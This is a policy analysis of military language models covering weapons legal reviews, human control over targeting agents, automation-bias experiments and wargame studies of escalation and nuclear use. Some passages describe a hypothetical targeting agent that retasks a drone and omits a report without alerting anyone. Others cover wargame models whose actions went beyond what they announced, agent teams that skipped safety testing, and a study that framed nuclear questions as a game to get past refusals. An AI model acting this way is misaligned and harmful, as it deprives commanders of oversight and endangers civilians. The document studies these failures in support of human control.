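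| Nominating targets | Same, unless the model reliably refuses | Caught by Buchan's test; doubtful under US practice | Caught when people plan or decide on an attack |
| Tasking armed drones | Same, unless the model reliably refuses | Caught | Caught |

The intercepted calls are the hardest case. A model's summary may be background reading when it is written, but a week later a targeting officer may rely on it to decide that a man on the phone is a commander. If the model mistranslated a nickname, it made the error before anyone thought of the work as targeting. A norm on the system catches the error only if the reviewer foresaw that summaries could be used for targeting, and a norm on the use catches it only if someone traces the decision back to the summary.

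The most workable arrangement would keep legal responsibility attached to the use and require the system to be tested before it reaches a headquarters. It would also require developers to provide test results and notice of changes, which nobody else can supply. Conditions on the model alone are too imprecise. The nearest existing procedure is the legal review of weapons, which was designed for equipment that changes little after approval.

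### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue that legal reviews are essential but insufficient for military AI. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct such reviews. General-purpose models are harder to review because developers update them often, users set their function with a prompt, and companies hold most of the test evidence.

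Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, so a reviewer must decide whether an updated model counts as new. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can hack back, but not after a change that only makes a drone lighter. Britain's stated policy is stricter and calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an update which alters behaviour should trigger the duty to review again, because the system in use is no longer the one lawyers reviewed.

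Buchan's test is sensible for a drone, whose engineers know what they changed, but harder to apply to a language model. A new version may summarise Arabic better and handle place names worse, and the army will not know whether the change is material until it has tested the new version. Time for testing is also short. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and targeting software stops recognising them. The software may need an update within hours.

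A prompt can change the function without any update, so the expected use that reviewers must judge becomes whatever users ask for. In principle, the British rule would require a new review when an analyst switches from requesting summaries to requesting target nominations, because the use has changed. In practice, no purchase or engineering work would alert the reviewer.

Reviewers can approve particular uses instead of the model as a whole. Buchan gives the example of an armed driverless vehicle that identifies people accurately at low speed in good weather and poorly at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it with a checklist of conditions for commanders. For a language model, the checklist might allow summaries in three tested languages and forbid target nominations. These conditions would work as a norm on the use, and someone would have to enforce them through the interface,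 training or access controls.

The developer holds most of the evidence for such a list. A state that buys a weapon must reach its own legal conclusion rather than rely on the vendor's, but Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical expertise among the obstacles to getting the necessary information. Full disclosure would solve only part of this problem, because developers do not normally test for compliance with the law of war. Good test results can also mislead. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a model distinguishes civilians from combatants, its success may be "more luck than judgement".

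States could fix some of this without a new treaty. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), an earlier article by the same two lawyers, recommends asking which functions of a tool international law regulates, whether or not the tool counts as a weapon. The lawyers also find a legal basis for wider reviews in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law. That duty is not limited to new weapons or to the period before fielding. The Wire suggests that procurement contracts require developers to track versions and log behaviour. This is the cheapest proposal and probably the most useful, because reviewers can't assess a change to the model if they don't know about it.

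*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes state-controlled systems in which armed forces can replace one commercial model with another, which would make them less dependent on any single developer. But each replacement would change the model behind the same interface, and lawyers would have to decide again whether their last review still applied.

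## Can human judgement and control be applied to language-model agents?

A legal review happens before software enters service. Once the software is running, the norms rely on human judgement and control, which means that people make decisions on the use of force and can change them. An agent can work within that requirement if its task is narrow and an officer can check its sources. It is much harder to see how an agent could do so while it rapidly selects what the officer reads.

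### What the requirement demands in practice

The person in charge has to understand the situation, have time to decide and be able to refuse or stop. The Geneva experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, is a useful yardstick, although it covers only weapons. Under the draft, a human would assess the legal obligations, and those responsible would have to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Under an earlier draft, the effects were also to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Negotiators deleted those words, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for their return.

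Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Investigators must also be able to trace any outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A click on an "approve" button identifies a person but doesn't show that they understood what they were approving.

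### An agent in a targeting cell

Suppose a commander types an order for a language-model agent to find the mobile rocket launchers in a river valley and nominate as targets those that aircraft can hit before dark. The agent has access to drone video, intercepted calls, old reports and a list of protected sites.

The agent first breaks the order into smaller tasks, and in doing so decides whether "launchers" includes lorries that carry spare rockets. A staff officer would once have decided that or asked. The agent then chooses what information to retrieve, which used to be an analyst's job. It retrieves last night's video and phone calls but skips a week-old report that aid lorries use the same road. The video shows a lorry with long tubes under a tarpaulin, and a caller mentions "pipes", which the model interprets as a code word for rockets. The match is still doubtful, so the agent sends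 a second drone to look, then judges the new pictures sufficient without alerting anyone. It ranks the lorry third of forty possible targets because an aircraft is nearby, and writes a short recommendation with a map and two pictures.

That recommendation is the first thing the reviewing officer sees. By then the software has replaced human choices about what the order meant, which evidence to collect, what it showed, whether it was enough and which targets came first. The officer can still refuse the strike, but has no reason to look for a report that isn't mentioned on the screen.

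*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. The paper predicts that a doctor who relies on such a model is unlikely to notice the missing finding on their own. This prediction is an inference from earlier research on automation, and nobody has tested it on a targeting staff.

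### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that some uses of agents cannot meet the requirement at all. Davidovic, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, had presented the argument at the REAIM summit in A Coruña that February, according to BABL AI (2026), the company where Davidovic is chief ethics officer. The reasoning has four steps:

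1. Nearly all governance proposals call for human judgement somewhere in the kill chain. At a bare minimum, that judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
2. The gathering and interpretation of data largely explain why a force struck one target and not another.
3. When an agent built on a language model does this work, initiative and interpretation pass from people to the agent.
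4. Human judgement therefore no longer explains the outcome in any substantial way, and a signature at the end does not restore it.

The third step depends on four features of agents. First, agents can take the initiative by directing sensors and deciding when to consult a person. Even if programmers write a rule about when to ask, a language model may have to interpret it. Second, agents draw conclusions from incomplete or conflicting reports. Third, they pursue goals. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" could create its own sub-goals and reorder them when a new radar track appears, reworking what the commander intended. Fourth, their memory changes. An agent might raise its threat rating for a quiet area because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush. It could then give different advice in two situations that look identical to an officer, who could not easily tell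 whether the difference came from better information or a mistake.

Davidovic applies this to data fusion, the merging of many sources into one picture, and to battle management. The main example is Lattice, command software from the US company Anduril that combines sensor feeds, recommends actions and can assign tasks to drones and weapons. Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language model, so the paper considers what such a system would do if it were. In another example, a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks which. An agent could search every feed and notice a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing. Older software could not have taken on a goal that nobody had programmed. Armed forces want agents because they can do this, but this ability also shifts interpretation to the machine.

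The paper answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent which rewrites its plan as events change ends up too far from anything its developers intended. The second is that humans could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that only another AI system could keep up, and that the humans supervising that system would be judging whether the agents were working properly, not whether a target was lawful. The third is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a video alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's omission explains the error.

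Governments could ban these agents from data fusion and battle management, but Davidovic rejects this as unrealistic because armed forces and industry are already adopting them. The other option is to rethink the role of human judgement. Governments would stop treating it as the main safeguard where it cannot work, and would limit how remote it may be from the outcome. They would also develop new tests, including tests of people and machines together, and build in controls that no language model interprets. Davidovic warns that human involvement otherwise becomes "window dressing".

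### Control exercised beforehand

The opposing view is that people can exercise control before the system starts. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this view even for weapons that nobody can recall after launch. Wood compares them to an office thermostat that adjusts the heating by itself. If the room is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the owner is at fault for forgetting to change the setting, but the thermostat was still under control. Wood calls such systems "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading", and argues that targeting parameters and limits on deployment can keep a weapon in the first category. On this view, requiring live supervision of every system would effectively ban autonomous weapons.

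This works well for responsibility. A commander who sends an agent into the valley without mentioning aid lorries has been careless in much the same way as the owner of the thermostat. It works less well for control, because the agent has to interpret the word "launcher", while a thermostat doesn't have to interpret a temperature. Ordinary code can confine an agent to one valley until dark, however the model interprets the order. Rules of engagement are harder to enforce with code. A program can block any nomination within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but if a rule requires two independent sources, something has to judge whether they are independent.

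Commanders have always relied on staff who filter information for them. Davidovic's prosecutor likewise relied on a human, the police officer who withheld the alibi. But an analyst who leaves out a report has exercised human judgement, under military discipline and the law of armed conflict, and the commander can ask the analyst why. The commander can also ask an agent, but its answer is newly generated text that may not match the steps it took.

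Human planners do not always outperform AI tools. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action met that standard. The comparison favours the AI tools because it sets the best of several against typical human performance in a simulation. It also tested problems such as fuel, timing and routes, which are easier to score than whether a man on a phone is a combatant.

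The result matters if human judgement is meant to prevent mistakes, because an accurate agent might then protect civilians better than a tired staff, but it matters much less if the purpose is to have a person answer for each death. Governments seldom say which purpose they have in mind. Giving agents the lead meets resistance even within the US military's academic institutions. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* calls the commercial model of agents as "primary drivers" fundamentally inappropriate for military command and favours software that assists people within defined boundaries.

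Davidovic is right that an officer's final signature cannot make up for evidence the officer never saw. The argument shows that human control is missing from agents as their sellers describe them, but it does not rule out agents that leave enough of the interpretation to people. Much depends on whether reviewers catch errors when they have the chance.

### How often people catch the machine's errors

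Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested the first kind of error in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one of them was marked. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). Accuracy in cases of disagreement fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second.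 But the participants were not soldiers, and the task did not resemble real targeting. They also could not look at the marked picture again, which makes deferring to a second opinion more understandable.

Future officers did better in a different test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and differences between the groups were adjusted for, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so the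 cadets' training had not made them better at accepting good advice.

This is the most encouraging evidence for keeping a human in charge, but it covers only the easier part of the problem. The cadets could check the advice against a picture and a guide, and this comparison excluded the rounds that hid an identifying feature. The experiment also didn't test omissions, the kind of error that would hide the aid lorries.

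A programming experiment comes closer to reviewing an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, from beginners to advanced programmers, supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 79 per cent of the defects they missed. A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between.

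The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's errors less often when a correction took extra work. The effect of time pressure is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, notes that some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

### Four minutes per target

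If agents send 300 nominations to a targeting cell during a ten-hour shift and two reviewers split them equally, each reviewer has 600 minutes for 150 nominations, or four minutes per nomination. This assumes no breaks, phone calls or handovers.

| Nominations per shift | Time for each if one reviewer checks it | Time for each if both must check it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
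| 300 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 600 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,500 | 48 seconds | 24 seconds |

The number of AI-generated solutions can grow far faster than the staff available to review them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier experiment, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. To keep pace, two people splitting one tool's output would have had about 1.2 seconds to read each solution. In practice they would need software to choose which solutions to read, so they would be handing it another decision.

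Yet four minutes may be enough for a radar station that analysts have watched for months, while an hour may be too little for the lorry if the reviewer has only the agent's summary. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time helped, or at least went with more careful work. But the successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so visible activity was a poor guide. A log of four minutes and twenty clicks therefore cannot establish that anyone exercised judgement.

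### Agents that check other agents

An army short of reviewers might have agents check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. It compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running the same version of Claude. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both.

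Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but five or less with two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm or try to fix it. Statistically, those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the difference. Each agent tended to keep to its own part of the job, as people do when they assume that somebody else is responsible.

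Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions stressed safety. Giving one agent authority over the safety of the whole product and having the manager write a safety document for everyone worked most reliably. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the lapse in responsibility explained the results less well. The experiments used only Claude models and civilian tasks, so the numbers do not carry over to targeting. But the experiments are good evidence that a test of one agent cannot predict how a team will behave. In the valley, one agent might translate the calls correctly and another might rank the targets correctly, while neither checks who else uses the road.

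### What would count as compliance

A test of compliance for agents has to borrow from what the norms ask of weapons and decision aids. A reasonable version would require the following:

- A named commander sets the target types, area, period and maximum number of nominations. Ordinary code enforces the measurable limits, so that the language model cannot reinterpret them.
- The agent stops for a person at fixed points, such as before it treats an apparently civilian vehicle as military.
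- The reviewer can open the original evidence and see which sources the agent searched, skipped or found in conflict. Analysts regularly search for what it missed.
- The reviewer can reject a nomination, halt the agent and recall recommendations it has already sent.
- Nobody lets the agent's memory change its behaviour unchecked. The campaign group Article 36, which takes its name from the treaty provision on weapons reviews, lists "preventing changes in systems without meaningful human control" among the core elements of control in its *A36 march GGE briefing note* (2025).
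- Testers try out the agents and their reviewers together, at the expected pace, and plant known errors among the nominations. The share that reviewers catch is much better evidence of judgement than the minutes they spend.

An agent that searches approved databases and returns the original documents could meet these conditions fairly easily. The agent in the valley would fail most of them. To pass, it would have to ask the commander about the spare rockets, show the report it skipped and let an analyst decide what "pipes" meant. The cell would also have to accept fewer nominations. A cap of 50 per shift would allow 24 minutes for each, but the cell would lose much of the speed that armed forces want from agents.

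## How do language models behave in simulated wars?

In simulated wars, language models usually escalate, sometimes choose civilian targets, and threaten nuclear strikes far more often than they launch them. How aggressive they are depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the rules of the game. Proposals for norms rest partly on these experiments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), for example, cites two of them in arguing that states could not realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armed forces deployed such models today. Because such a strong claim draws on simulations, their design matters as much as their results.

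### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), the experiment closest to real targeting work, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional countries through 14 turns of an air war. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Each model ran 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

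The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals. The rule of distinction forbids these strikes. The dual-use target rate is the same average for strikes on places that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as power stations. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, but only after careful checks on proportionality and precautions.

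To measure how many civilian deaths models tolerate, Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed death toll, the average of three real attacks recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a power facility as 10, a port as 19, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. One measure averages the tolls of all strikes on these targets, and another averages only the deadliest strike from each simulation.

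Suppose a model runs two simulations. In the first, it bombs an airbase, a bridge, a power facility, a railway station and a refugee camp. In the second, it bombs two bridges and a port.

- Civilian target rate: one strike over two simulations, or 0.5.
- Dual-use target rate: six strikes over two simulations, or 3.
- Mean deaths per strike: 131 in the first simulation plus 29 in the second, divided by seven strikes, or 22.9.
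- Average worst strike: 86 and 19, or 52.5.

The airbase adds nothing to any score, even if civilians live beside it. The mean can also fall when a model does more damage. If the model bombed ten more bridges, expected deaths would rise from 160 to 210, but the mean would fall to 12.4.

The real results were as follows:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Mean deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Mean deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
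|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

GPT-4o and Gemini were significantly less likely than LLaMA to strike a civilian target at all. The difference in the number of such strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA and Gemini. The region made little difference. All three models tolerated more deaths as the war went on.

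Six countries with three actions a turn can take 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were under 1.5 per cent of the possible total, but few armies would accept that rate from a human targeting officer. The list of actions labelled the targets, so the models did not mistake a hospital for a barracks. The experiment therefore measures which labelled targets a model will choose, not whether it can recognise a civilian lorry in blurred video. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and the experiment had no human players for comparison.

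Newer tests are more like law exams than simulated wars. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models' answers to 136 military scenarios for compliance with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on equipment in the field, scored 31 per cent. Refusal rates were a poor guide to compliance. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more requests than Claude but complied less often when it answered. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on American rules for the conduct of war and also found systematic failures.

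### The first escalation experiments

Drinkall adapted the simulation from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which studied five models that are now obsolete. In each run, a single model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The prompts did not mention a simulation and told the model that its actions would have real consequences. A country received −2 points for de-escalating, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike, so it would take 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear strike.

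All five models built up their armed forces, and all escalated at the start, even when the scenario began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average escalation score rising from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions by the four models with safety training, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. They made up about 7 per cent of actions by GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training. One of its outputs read, "We have it! Let's use it." This contrast may be the study's most lasting result, because further training can remove a model's safeguards.

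*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's decisions. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, so they were poor stand-ins for particular people.

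### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a number to rank it, but the models saw only the descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat against major cities was 850, and an attack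 on the capital and population centres was 1,000. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the game's accident rule, which sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. In one of those games it had ordered several battlefield nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets".

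The models also misled each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games. Without a deadline, it reached level 450 in 17 per cent of games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. That is probably right, but the games with deadlines also had different and often more alarming storylines, so the deadline alone may not explain the change.

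News coverage focused on one figure, 95 per cent. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) applied it to the use of nuclear weapons, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the press release from Payne's own university, applied it to signalling and threats. The paper reports that figure both for games in which the two sides signalled and for games with "tactical nuclear use". The second count covers every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, so it may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne nonetheless told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons "routinely".

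Such actions also look more common when counted by game than by decision. Across the 21 games, Payne's data list 28 actions at 450 or above before the last turn. Even if both players had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of roughly 650 actions, or about 11 per cent.

### Rules that rewarded escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. A concession gave territory to the opponent, which may be enough to explain why no model made one. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests training or a concern for reputation as possible causes.

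Another rule favoured actual nuclear use. The threats at 850 and 950 had the same effect on territory as a lesser threat at 350 until one side crossed the 450 threshold, after which they had their full effect. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which could only make them more extreme.

Some of the prompts also encouraged nuclear use. One scenario warned of an imminent enemy attack and stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another acknowledged the nuclear taboo but added that, with the regime's survival at stake, "all options must be considered". A model that launches a nuclear strike after reading such a prompt may simply be following it.

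All three models played under the same rules, so the rules do not easily explain the differences between them. But the models did not play the same mix of scenarios. Claude played six of its 14 games under a deadline and Gemini played ten, so even the comparison between models is less reliable than it looks in the table.

### Tests without a game to win

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without a contest for territory. The models answered multiple-choice questions on 76 crises, in which they had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon.

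Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so its behaviour in Payne's deadline games was at least partly due to their design. But a single multiple-choice question cannot show how a crisis builds up over many turns.

Inconsistency is the more troubling result for a military user. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across models, 31 per cent of choices were nuclear for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

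*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested still newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Prompts that primed the models for coercion made all eight more escalatory, while prompts that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation. The paper counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, so the results provide little evidence about readiness to use force. They do show that newer models are still sensitive to framing.

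### What the simulations measure

Role-play makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may be following its assigned character. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that treated its own unpredictability as a tool, but the briefing for one of the two leaders described that leader as unpredictable. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This answers part of the objection, but a model's unpredictable behavior when playing that leader is still weak evidence about the model itself.

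Role-play can also hide refusals. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, would not answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. The study therefore presented the decision as a move in an academic game, in which launching always won and the enemy could not retaliate. This produced answers to analyse but removed a safeguard that a real user might have met. Some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues.

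An expert quoted by Common Dreams suggested that models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Human players in wargames face no real stakes either, so the fairest test is to put people and models through the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did this with geopolitical crises. Both the people and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so escalation in a game is not peculiar to models. The people fell in the middle of the range.

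Small changes in wording can alter results even when the meaning stays the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Reformatting a character description without changing its content shifted how the players behaved. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few prompt variations, as does Drinkall.

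The experiments also differ from military practice in two ways. They tested commercial models, many of which developers have since replaced, while armed forces may use government versions with different safeguards. Most of the experiments also put a model in charge of a country. A model that summarises reports for a targeting officer has a much smaller role, where a bad summary may do more harm than a tendency to escalate.

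Drinkall replies that differences between models still matter to a buyer. If three models face the same scenarios and one strikes civilian targets in four times as many simulations as another, choosing between them is partly a choice about legal and moral risk. This is persuasive as long as the buyer doesn't treat the ranking as permanent. Claude Sonnet 4 made nuclear threats freely in Payne's games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the multiple-choice test. A buyer could also be misled by looking at only one figure. In the same test, Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

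### What a norm could require

These experiments are good enough to support a duty to test before use. That duty could require armed forces to run competing models through the same scenarios, using the exact version, prompts and tools they plan to deploy, and to repeat the tests after any update. The inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues found are a strong reason to run each question many times. Drinkall's results justify testing with long simulations as well as single questions, since the models' tolerance for civilian deaths rose in later turns. Officers should take the same tests, because without their scores nobody can tell whether a model is more dangerous than the staff it assists.

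A norm could also disqualify a model for a bad test result. If a model proposes bombing a labelled hospital in a test, the armed force cannot ignore that, however artificial the scenario.

A good result proves much less. A model that strikes a civilian target in one simulation out of ten has about a 4 per cent chance of striking none in 30 simulations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such strikes occur in fewer than one simulation in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 simulations without one. Even that result would apply only to the situations tested, and an enemy in a real war would look for situations the testers had missed.

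## What would keep language models out of nuclear decisions?

No existing commitment would keep language models out of nuclear decisions altogether. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have a similar policy. But a model could still summarise the warning of an attack or draft the options for a response. Armed forces would give up almost nothing by banning models from the launch order itself. Rules for the earlier steps are harder to agree on, because models could be useful there and states could hardly check whether their rivals were using them.

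### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, people, procedures and links through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Much of it is secret, and the details vary by country. The best-known sequence is the American one, which has roughly six steps for an incoming missile attack. A language model could be used at any of them. The right-hand column lists possible rather than confirmed uses.

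| Step | What happens | What a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of missile launches, and radars then track the missiles | Merge sensor alerts with intelligence reports |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and where it is heading | Summarise the warning data and suggest causes of a false alarm |
| Conference | Commanders and advisers join the president on a secure call | Brief latecomers and answer questions |
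| Options | Advisers present prepared war plans and their likely effects | Draft, shorten or rank the options |
| Order | The president picks an option and proves their identity with a code | Turn the decision into a formatted order or, at the extreme, issue one |
| Execution | Crews check that the order is authentic and launch | Relay the order or, as an agent, trigger the launch |

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. After the military detects the launch, assesses it and calls the president, the president may have under ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and nobody else has to agree. Under those conditions, a two-paragraph summary can influence the decision more than anything else the president has read.

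A nuclear decision could also come after weeks of conventional war. By then, commanders would have had time to use the same planning and intelligence tools as in any other campaign, including software such as Maven.

### What governments have promised

In a 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is a policy that each government can change. The word "informing" makes it broader than most later pledges because it covers the steps before the order. The US-led Political Declaration included the same wording in February 2023, but the final version that November left it out. The 2024 REAIM Blueprint, which China did not endorse, also uses this wording.

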